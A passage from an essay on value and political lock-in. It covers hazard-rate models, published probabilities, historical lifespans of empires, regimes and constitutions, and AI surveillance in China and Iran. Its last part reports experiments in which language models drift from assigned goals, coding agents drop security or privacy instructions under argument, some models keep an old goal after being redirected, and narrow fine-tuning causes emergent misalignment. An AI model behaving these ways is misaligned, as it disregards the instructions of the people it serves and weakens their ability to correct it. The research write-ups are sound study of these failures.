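He developed the example for extinction, but says the model also applies to lasting improvements in institutions or values. For lock-in, r has two parts: the rate at which the lock-in would have ended anyway, and the rate at which a free society would fall into one later. Suppose a lock-in would last a million years on average, and a free society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of becoming locked in. Preventing a lock-in today would then make a difference for only about 10,000 years on average, because another would probably follow. In the long run, the world would be locked in 99% of the time, even though every lock-in eventually ended.

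Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will probably enter one eventually. Karnofsky makes the same point about societies that oppose lock-in, since they keep getting more chances to change their minds. A free society could escape this only if its annual chance of lock-in fell, and Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a world where bad lock-ins had become permanently very unlikely would already have stabilised itself to some degree. The two-state example leaves out differences between the values that could be locked in. A later lock-in might hold much better or much worse values than the one prevented, so prevention could make a lasting difference even if some lock-in was bound to happen.

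### Whether hazards will fall

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he isn't sure that dangers will decline. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered pathogens or hostile AI. He also notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the risks that now cause the most concern, so further technology may bring risks that nobody imagines today.

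The philosopher David Thorstad develops this doubt in *High risk, low reward*, which challenges the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He assumes a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safer period.

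The same arithmetic applies to a regime on its way to lock-in. Even if it would eventually become almost indestructible, it will probably fall first if that takes a long time. If it has a 20% chance of falling in each century before its machinery becomes reliable, it has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

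Humanity may grow wiser, which is one reason to expect existential risk to fall. Thorstad grants that institutions may become more united and patient, but doubts that this could reduce risk by the several orders of magnitude the hypothesis requires. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged with all the others, the resulting government would have only twenty times as many people to care about.

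Another reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, societies value extra consumption less as they get richer, so they spend more on safety, and risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks come from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but each country would prefer that others pay for global safety.

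Thorstad is writing about humanity's survival, and some of his objections are weaker when applied to a dominant institution run by AI. Such an institution would have no rivals it could leave to reduce the risks, and perhaps no elections to shorten its outlook. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage its risks, because the questions it raises are too large for his paper. That scenario is close to the one that matters for lock-in. His objection about technology still applies, since every new tool that a regime adopts to protect itself could fail or be turned against it. So does his demand for a mechanism strong enough to produce the fall in risk that the argument requires. Backups and AI enforcers are such mechanisms for some hazards, though nobody has observed how far they would reduce the total risk.

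### Published probabilities

Researchers have published estimates for several different events that they call lock-in or something similar, and these estimates are easy to misread.

The highest estimates concern feasibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference from aliens. They think their arguments should lead readers to assign this a probability of at least 20%. Both figures are about whether people with advanced AI could build such a society if they wanted to. They don't cover how likely anyone is to try, which the paper discusses only briefly.

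80,000 Hours estimates a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%. It is sensitive to modest changes, since doubling each factor would raise it eightfold, to 2.5%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate would be too low if people took it as a reason to resist less.

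The estimate also covers only totalitarian regimes. It excludes a takeover by misaligned AI, gradual disempowerment, and a permanent constitution that leaves people mostly free. It may also exclude the dictatorship that MacAskill considers more likely, in which citizens are designed to approve of their ruler and need no surveillance. But it is not limited to world government, because 80,000 Hours includes cases in which one large country is lost to totalitarianism.

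80,000 Hours' newsletter about the same research, *Why Orwell would hate AI*, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" and mentions that others have gone as high as 5%. The 5% figure matches Bryan Caplan's estimate, quoted in 80,000 Hours' main article, of the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, this is about 0.5% per century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure of 0.3%. The difference in time span explains most of the apparent disagreement, although the two estimates also define the outcome differently.

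Caplan's figure is very weak evidence about permanence. A world government with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year would have a 37% chance of lasting the thousand years he requires, but practically no chance of lasting 20,000. His conditional estimates are more informative. The probability falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality has a smaller effect, lowering the probability to 3% if parents remain free to choose and raising it to 10% if governments regulate its use extensively. Political unification therefore matters far more in his estimates than genetic screening, but he was writing well before the present generation of AI.

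In 2025, MacAskill made a broader estimate, that the expected variance in the value of the future would fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he is estimating how much of the uncertainty about the future's value will be resolved this century. He attributed most of the fall to things other than extinction or AI takeover.

MacAskill's estimate that expected variance will fall by a third this century does not imply a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will turn out either good or bad, with even odds. Expected variance falls by a third if there is a one-in-three chance that some event this century settles the outcome completely and the odds otherwise stay even. It falls by just as much if nothing gets locked in but the century is certain to move the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. The estimate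 is consistent with either case, or a mixture of the two. It also depends on his expectation that AGI will probably arrive in the next few decades, for which he cites forecasts of 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 from the prediction site Metaculus.

Karnofsky gives no probability, and describes lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supported it. He imagines three kinds of long-run future: governments might fix whatever features of society they choose, competition might fill the galaxy with whoever works and fights hardest, or events might stay open and unpredictable. He supposes that the three are equally likely only to illustrate that a century that determined which of them happened would be extremely important, even if the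 result was an open future.

Most of Karnofsky's argument does not depend on lock-in. If AI leads to a world that people no longer run, this century could be humanity's last chance to shape that transition, even if billions of years of unpredictable change follow. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the technical argument that he lacked. It strengthened the case that a very stable society is possible, but left the probability that somebody will build one as uncertain as before.

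## What past and present regimes show

Nobody has yet governed a country with AI enforcers, so all measured hazard rates come from political orders run by people. Historians and political scientists have dated when hundreds of empires, states, dictatorships and constitutions began and ended. They can use those dates to estimate whether an order becomes more or less likely to end as it ages. An order would have a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of ending kept falling.

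### Empires and states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. It found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age, so one that had lasted 200 years was as likely to fall in the coming year as one that had lasted 20. The average lifetime was about 220 years, which corresponds to a roughly 0.45% chance of collapse each year.

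Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated Arbesman's analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifetime was 298 years, with a standard deviation of 310. A constant hazard would make the two figures equal. A formal test also found no significant departure from a constant hazard. The test was lenient because the 298-year mean came from the same data being tested, but a similar result from a sample four times as large still gives Arbesman some support.

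The longest-lasting empires fit less well. At a constant hazard of 1 in 298 a year, about 0.2 of 168 empires should reach 2,000 years, but Ciliberti's sample contains two of roughly that age, the Pandyan dynasty of southern India and Elam in Iran. A few empires may have been much sturdier than the rest. The mismatch may also come from how empires are dated, since his source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a new one. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) excludes Elam and 29 other polities because their dates or statehood were too uncertain.

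An empire's risk of collapse does not fall as it gains centuries of experience. Ciliberti attributes this to neighbours that compete for the same resources and adapt as fast as the empire does, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. If he is right, competition keeps the risk constant, and a dominant institution with no competitors, as might exist under lock-in, could escape it.

Ciliberti also counted how many modern countries each empire covered over time. Empires that lasted less than three centuries grew to their greatest size and stayed there until they collapsed. Longer-lived ones usually shrank over the last fifth of their lives but were still large when they fell, so size was a poor guide to security in his data. He infers that empires usually ended because of a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall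 of Empires* (2026) instead fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to maritime, land-based and wartime empires. That curve describes territory, so it does not give the chance that an empire of a certain age will end.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result with 324 states from before 1800. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then stopped rising. The team found this pattern in two separate databases, according to the website Resilience. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted far longer than usual. Scheffer and his colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions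 that extract wealth from the population might make older states more fragile. Hanson's argument about rot would predict much the same increase in fragility.

Fragile states tend to fall early, which lowers the average hazard among the survivors. This can't explain the early rise in hazard, but it could explain the plateau, because individual states might keep weakening after 200 years while the surviving group became sturdier on average.

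The early rise could be an artifact of how states were counted. Kemp, a member of Scheffer's team, counted a polity as a state only if its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that broke up when its founder died would often fail this test. Leaving out such early failures makes the first decades of a state's life look safer than they were, though this alone seems unlikely to explain a rise that continued for two hundred years.

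Kemp also acknowledges that historians use the word "end" loosely. In his database, one entry ends and another begins when Rome changes from a republic to an empire, or when a warlord replaces a Chinese dynasty with his own. Many of these events changed who ruled but left most of the system in place. He mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law. This would imply that a dynasty's risk of ending fell as it aged, but a sample of 22 is weak evidence.

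The studies disagree about the shape of the curve, but none found a hazard nearly low enough for permanence. An even chance of lasting a million years would need a yearly hazard nearly 5,000 times lower than the one Ciliberti measured.

### Rulers, autocracies and constitutions

Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg examined the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*. Half of all reigns ended within ten years, and the chance that a reign would end did not depend on how long it had already lasted. But the office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years. Someone who measured only reigns, or only dynasties, would have underestimated how long a Chinese political institution could last.

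The same difficulty arises with modern dictatorships. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules that determine which group the leaders come from. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated President Sadat, because his colleague Mubarak took over. Iran's regime ended in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah and began a new autocratic regime.

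Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year and monarchies at about 2%. At those rates, half of all military regimes would be gone in five years and half of all monarchies in 34. Individual autocrats lasted about seven years on average before somebody removed them, half as long as the average regime.

These figures are averages for each type, so they don't show whether a particular regime becomes safer with age. A group's combined hazard can fall without any member becoming safer. Suppose that, at these rates, equal numbers of military regimes and monarchies start in the same year. Their combined hazard is 7.5% at first. After twenty years, most of the military regimes have gone and the combined hazard is about 2.9%, although both types are as fragile as before. A regime's long survival therefore doesn't prove that it has strengthened itself, because it may have been less fragile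 from the start.

More than half of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes led to another autocratic regime, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. Geddes and her co-authors warn that counting only democratisation as the end of a regime makes autocratic regimes appear twice as durable as they are. But the longer figure, the time until democratisation, is the relevant one for people who want to know when they will next have a say in government.

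A ruler's prospects after losing power also affect how regimes end. Among dictators without a strong party or unified army to restrain them, 69% faced exile, prison or death on leaving office, compared with 37% of those in dominant-party regimes. Geddes and her co-authors think this helps explain why unrestrained dictators seldom negotiate their departure. Machines that could not desert would give such a ruler even less reason to negotiate.

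Some regimes may become fragile again after a stable period. *Cliophysics*, which applies methods from reliability engineering to modern African polities, finds a U-shaped failure rate in some countries. The risk is high when a polity is new, falls and levels off, then rises again as the government loses legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern ranked as seriously or extremely fragile on an index of state effectiveness.

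Written constitutions are the closest historical precedent for the document that an AI enforcer might uphold. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. The paper estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than twenty years.

The constitutions' hazard does eventually fall with age. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), Elkins reports that it peaks at about 27 deaths per 1,000 in the fifteenth year and declines to about 20 per 1,000 by the fiftieth. The level of this curve is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate, because even at the peak rate every year, 58% of constitutions would reach twenty. The curve's shape is probably more reliable than its level. Permanence would need the hazard to keep falling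 towards zero, and a drop of about a quarter over 35 years is far short of that.

Elkins and his colleagues trace the end of most constitutions to an executive who wants more power than the constitution allows. Wars and crises make the temptation stronger. If other people are likely to enforce the limits, the executive may hold back. If amendment is easy, the executive may amend the constitution instead of discarding it, so constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and Ginsburg and Melton credit the survival of Norway's mainly to how easily Norwegians can change it.

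This complicates the comparison with an AI-enforced constitution. Human constitutions have often survived by changing, and a founder who wants to lock in particular values would not allow that. Under the theory, a rigid constitution could still last if an executive were certain to fail at violating it and so had no reason to try, but no country has had enforcement that strong.

Constitutions and the political order behind them do not always end together. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, but its government remained authoritarian for most of that time, whatever the current text said. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned a constitution in 1980 that outlived his dictatorship, though with major amendments, which shows that a text can stay in force while the values of the people who use it change.

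### Values that outlived their institutions

Some economists claim to have found values that lasted for centuries after the institutions or events that produced them. Becker, Boeckh, Hainz and Woessmann (2016), in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, compared people in Eastern Europe living on either side of the Habsburg Empire's old border, within the same modern countries. The empire, which broke up in 1918, had a reputation for comparatively honest and competent officials. Almost a century later, people on the formerly Habsburg side trusted courts and police more and paid fewer bribes.

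During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that these towns were also more violent towards Jews in the 1920s than other towns, and sent more of them to their deaths after 1933. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, so contact with outsiders seems to have reduced the hatred. A regime that wanted to preserve its population's values could therefore try to limit contact with outsiders.

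The economist Morgan Kelly doubts much of this literature. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, including climate, religion and income, so a study of 400 districts does not have 400 independent observations. Suppose the districts fall into 25 clusters of 16 practically identical districts. The real sample size is then 25, so the standard error should be four times as large, and a result that appeared to be eight standard errors from zero is only two standard errors away.

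Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals by replacing the main historical variable with spatial noise, which is random numbers generated so that nearby places have similar values. In most cases, the noise predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. When he_replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable often appeared to predict it at high levels of significance.

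His criticism means that the number of published findings is not a reliable measure of how common persistence is, since the same statistical error could have produced many of them. It does not show that values fail to persist. Comparisons across a border are less exposed to the error than maps of a whole continent, though they are not immune, because people on one side of a border also resemble their neighbours. Even where the findings hold, they concern average differences between places, such as slightly more people trusting the police in one district than in another. That is very far from a world where nobody in power can hold a different view. But those differences in trust, if real, lasted for generations without any enforcement.

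### How some long-lived orders ended

Dates alone don't reveal which causes of collapse AI might remove, and for that a few cases are more useful than a large sample.

The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 74 years and had trouble at almost every succession. Stalin governed by terror until he died in 1953, and three years later Khrushchev denounced him at a party congress. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. By the early 1980s the leadership was so old that Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko all died in office within two and a half years. The Politburo then chose Gorbachev, who was 54. He relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections and refused to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989.

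Caplan's explanation, that contact with richer and freer countries demoralised the leaders, fits some of what followed. Boris Yeltsin, then a senior Soviet politician, visited an ordinary supermarket in Houston in 1989 and later wrote that it filled him with despair for his own people. In August 1991, hardliners who still believed in the system detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup failed within three days. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

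North Korea fits Caplan's argument poorly. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet communists did, and has passed on power twice despite bordering a far richer South Korea. It has done so largely by controlling what its people can see and hear. Even human rulers can therefore solve the problem of succession, although two successful transfers are not many.

Tokugawa Japan shows how a regime could gain an advantage by controlling a technology, and how it could lose it. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family took power in 1603, its government licensed gunsmiths and limited what they could make, and in the 1630s it cut off most foreign contact. Many villagers kept firearms to protect their crops from animals, so the popular story that Japan gave up the gun is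 exaggerated. But military technology barely advanced for two centuries, and no domestic rival could build a modern army.

In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The government had nothing to match them and signed a treaty the following year. Several Japanese domains then bought modern Western weapons, and in 1868 they helped to overthrow the government. The regime had lasted 265 years, somewhat less than Ciliberti's average for empires. Its control of weapons kept the peace at home until outsiders arrived with better ones. A world government that froze military technology everywhere would not face that threat, except from an extraterrestrial civilization.

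War has been the most direct way for totalitarian regimes to end. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge as regimes that fell to military defeat. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years and killed about a quarter of its people. They purged their own officers, some of whom fled to Vietnam, and raided Vietnamese villages. Vietnam invaded in December 1978, took the capital within two weeks and installed a government that included the officers who had fled. The worst of the killing ended, but Cambodia remained an autocracy, and one of those officers, Hun Sen, ran it for almost four decades.

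Force or an example from outside brought down each of these three regimes. The Soviet collapse also depended on soldiers refusing to attack.

### Rulers who never grow old

Dictators have often tried to live longer. Several Chinese emperors drank elixirs of immortality, and 80,000 Hours notes that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people. These efforts failed, but if medicine could extend dictators' lives, tyrannies might last far longer.

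Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if rulers stopped ageing. He applied a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method in medical research, to a database of political leaders to measure how a ruler's age changes the chance of losing power. The effect is small because coups, revolts and colleagues remove most autocrats before they die of old age.

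The average may be the wrong measure, though. In the discussion under *Against immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant finds Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring, because a small minority of dictators could matter far more than the typical one. If 2% of them could keep an unbreakable hold on their countries for a thousand years or more, the existing data would probably be too sparse to show it. Those few alone would add about twenty years to the average, five times Sandberg's figure. Every ruler in the database was mortal, so applying the model to an immortal ruler who spends centuries removing rivals requires extrapolation.

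The other hazards may also be changing. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Among the explanations he examines are that medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that they have become better at holding on to power. If they have become better at holding on to power, a growing share of them leave office because of old age, and abolishing it would add more than four years to their rule.

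### Autocracies that already use AI

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) offers some of the best evidence on whether AI helps a present-day autocracy. It matches records of local unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems, and finds that purchases rose after unrest. To test whether the systems worked, it uses the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather produced less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. The firms that won the contracts also later developed more new software, including products for private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

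This is good evidence that AI can make local protest less frequent. It is much weaker evidence about the chance that a regime falls, because most local protests never threaten the government. The data also stop before the nationwide protests of late 2022.

Those protests are central to the case for doubt. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system for predicting trouble must set a threshold for calling somebody a risk. A low threshold flags many harmless people, who then acquire a grievance, while a high one misses real opponents. Real opponents are so rare that false alarms soon outnumber correct ones. For example, if a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are genuine threats, it will catch nearly all ten and also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

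During the pandemic, a health code app in China gave each person a green, yellow or red status that determined whether they could travel or even leave home. Many people received red codes without an explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings, which showed that the system could be used for more than disease control. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. The government detained some of the protesters, but in December it abruptly dropped most of its restrictions.

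Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash": the government tightens control until the anger becomes dangerous, then suddenly relaxes it. The episode can also support the opposite conclusion, that a regime that retreats in time may last longer than one that never does. The Communist Party gave up a health policy, punished some of the people who had embarrassed it and remained in power.

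They argue that better AI would not remove the problem because dissent will always be rare, people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials and suppliers distort the data to please their superiors. Chinese and Iranian citizens have adapted in this way. But the claim that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" goes too far, because the number of false alarms depends on the system's error rate as well as on how rare dissent is. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million instead of one in a hundred, a scan of a million people would produce about one false alarm alongside the ten real threats.

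A government could reduce false alarms by checking each alarm again. Two further independent checks, each 99% accurate, would cut 10,000 false alarms to about one and still catch almost all of the real threats. Human analysts now do much of this checking, and Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that they can't keep up. AI systems that could investigate cases cheaply would help clear the backlog. They would probably make some of the same mistakes as each other, in which case the later checks would remove fewer errors. Automation would also weaken the third limit, because a machine has no career to advance by falsifying a report. People's ability to adapt seems the most durable of the three limits, at least while they still have private places to do so.

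After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras had not prevented the uprising, and to end it the regime depended on armed men who could have refused orders.

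In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian argues that AI gives autocrats new powers of surveillance, but they still depend on people to carry out the coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. East Germany showed this without AI. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, and a huge network of informers. In October 1989 the authorities knew that a large demonstration was coming in Leipzig and had forces ready. About 70,000 people marched, the forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

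### How far the record applies

Every regime in these datasets depended on human supporters who aged, died and could change sides, and nearly all of them had rivals beyond their borders. Present-day China and Iran are still regimes of this kind, so the historical hazard rates are a reasonable starting point for them and for any government that adds AI to a human police force over the next few years. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) gives a reason to adjust the rates even here, since Scheffer's team excluded states after 1800 partly because it thought modern states behave too differently from earlier ones.

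The historical record is much weaker evidence about a fully automated world government. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* names four conditions that together might stabilise the world's values without much deliberate effort: technological maturity, human immortality, AI systems that anyone can cheaply and reliably align with any goal, and a world where no goal makes its holders better at gaining power. No past society met even one of them. Someone who believes an AI regime could be very stable would still expect earlier regimes to end often, so the high rate at which they ended can't count for much against that belief.

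The obvious reply is that people in every age have thought their instruments of control were new. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, whose "social physics" was supposed to make whole populations governable through numbers. The political scientist James C. Scott later described how state plans based on such simplified pictures of society failed when real people didn't fit them. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), George Orwell imagined a ruling party that meant to keep power forever, partly by watching its members through screens in their homes. East Germany, whose Stasi ran some of the most thorough surveillance of the twentieth century, lasted 41 years.

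This reply deserves considerable weight against claims about surveillance. Censuses, files, informers and cameras gave rulers more information, and AI gives them still more. A regime with far better information than the Stasi could still fall if nobody would act on it. The reply is weaker against claims about enforcement. Earlier inventions made soldiers and police more effective, but rulers still had to persuade people to use those inventions. A machine that fires without a human operator would break that pattern, if it worked as its owner intended.

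Even a sceptic shouldn't put the chance of a real break with the past at zero. Suppose rulers had believed that each of ten earlier instruments would give them permanent control, and all ten had failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from past trials, would give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of success. After a hundred failures, the chance would be about 1 in 100. The rule is crude, and nobody can say how many past instruments should count. But over very long periods, a regime's chance of survival comes almost entirely from the possibility that its risk of collapse in any given year is negligible. The difference between 1 in 12 and 1 in 100 therefore matters far more than whether the average empire lasted 220 years or 298.

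Better evidence would have to come from a government that had replaced much of its police or army with machines and then faced a crisis like Leipzig's in 1989 or Moscow's in 1991. No government has yet done so.

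## What experiments with AI systems show about fixed and drifting values

No government has yet handed its police or army to machines, so the most direct evidence about AI enforcers comes from tests of existing AI systems. Researchers can test whether these systems keep the goals and values their designers gave them, as a founders' judge would have to. They can also test whether people and AI systems that learn from each other settle into beliefs that new evidence no longer changes, which could narrow a society's values even without an enforcer.

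Nearly all of these tests use language models, which learn to predict text and then receive further training to follow instructions and behave well. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which change only when somebody trains it, and on its context, which is the text it is processing. The context includes the model's instructions and the record of its work so far. Values can drift through changes to either the weights or the context.

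### Drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. They told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the model put into stocks that served its assigned goal than it did without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.2.

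All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift in every model. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting. As the record grew longer, the models also became more likely to copy earlier patterns in it.

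Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026, *Inherited Goal Drift*) repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They gave more explicit instructions and used a score that doesn't penalize a lapse once the model corrects it, which may explain part of the improvement over the first study's results. But the older GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions.

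They then gave each newer model the record of a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and asked it to continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

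Inherited drift is a problem for any institution that plans to use the working systems' records to brief fresh copies of its founding judge. GPT-5.1's results suggest that better training can make a model much more resistant to drift, at least when the right goal is clear.

Menon and colleagues also reversed the instructions after 15 steps to see whether models would adopt the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. This persistence might be useful to a founder who wanted to prevent amendments to a constitution, though a ruler who wanted to amend it would consider it a fault.

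Trained values can also override instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding systems a series of 12 programming tasks, with an instruction that favoured one value over another, and argued for the opposite in code comments. When the instruction put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini committed no violations at first but violated it in every run by the ninth task. It resisted drift when the instruction put security first. Another system, Grok Code Fast 1, abandoned an instruction to protect privacy when the researchers argued in comments that personal data would be more useful.

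These were small programs with artificially simple choices, but the results suggest that a founder couldn't rely on just giving an AI judge a constitution to read. The judge's training would also have to favour the constitution. Otherwise, anyone who could write to the judge might gradually persuade it to abandon its instructions by appealing to what it already valued.

Some drift may have simpler causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal is missing from the model's input at later steps, from "binding drift", in which the goal is still present but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. The paper tests a separate repair for each, outside the model. An institution could use similar software to keep showing its judges the constitution, but that would not help if they disagreed with it.

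### When narrow training changes general behaviour

An institution's AI systems would also need new training as the world changed, and even training on a narrow task can alter a model's behaviour elsewhere. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), about 20% of responses from GPT-4o showed this effect, as did about 50% from the more recent GPT-4.1.

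*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates of misaligned answers from models trained narrowly on medicine, finance or sports. On questions outside those subjects, the rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively, based on 1,344 answers from each model.

Other replications found the effect much less often. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Models usually learned the narrow task before their general behaviour got worse, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. But larger models tended to be more affected, which is discouraging for an institution that wants very capable enforcers.

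Misalignment rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 8 models and 13 sets of training data. They point out that the usual misalignment rate depends on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the score that counts as misaligned. The rate can also fail to distinguish bad values from a loss of ability, and two models with similar rates may misbehave in quite different ways. Rates of 27% in one study and 20% in another therefore do not show which model's values changed more.

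Researchers can sometimes reverse the effect, but the reversal may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but this result depended largely on differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. A model that changes so easily is unlikely to preserve a constitution unless its owner can keep correcting it.

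Correction can also leave hidden faults. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study in which three common remedies reduced bad behaviour but left some that appeared only in certain contexts, including ordinary ones. An institution that tested its repaired judges only in other contexts would put them back to work with the fault still there.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in the earliest training data of four models. Some began with much lower rates of misalignment, but all four still became misaligned after narrow training. Other methods look more promising. For example, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* cites a technique that suppresses certain internal patterns during training. It reduced the effect of insecure code roughly tenfold in one model.

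None of this gives people under a bad regime much reason to hope that its AI systems will drift towards better values. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that none of the replications it compares report a model becoming more aligned after narrow training. The researchers who ran them mostly chose training data likely to cause harm, so the results don't show how likely ordinary drift is to improve a model's values. But a change in an AI enforcer's values could easily replace one cruel policy with another, or make the enforcer dangerous to everyone, including its owner.

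### How well trained values last

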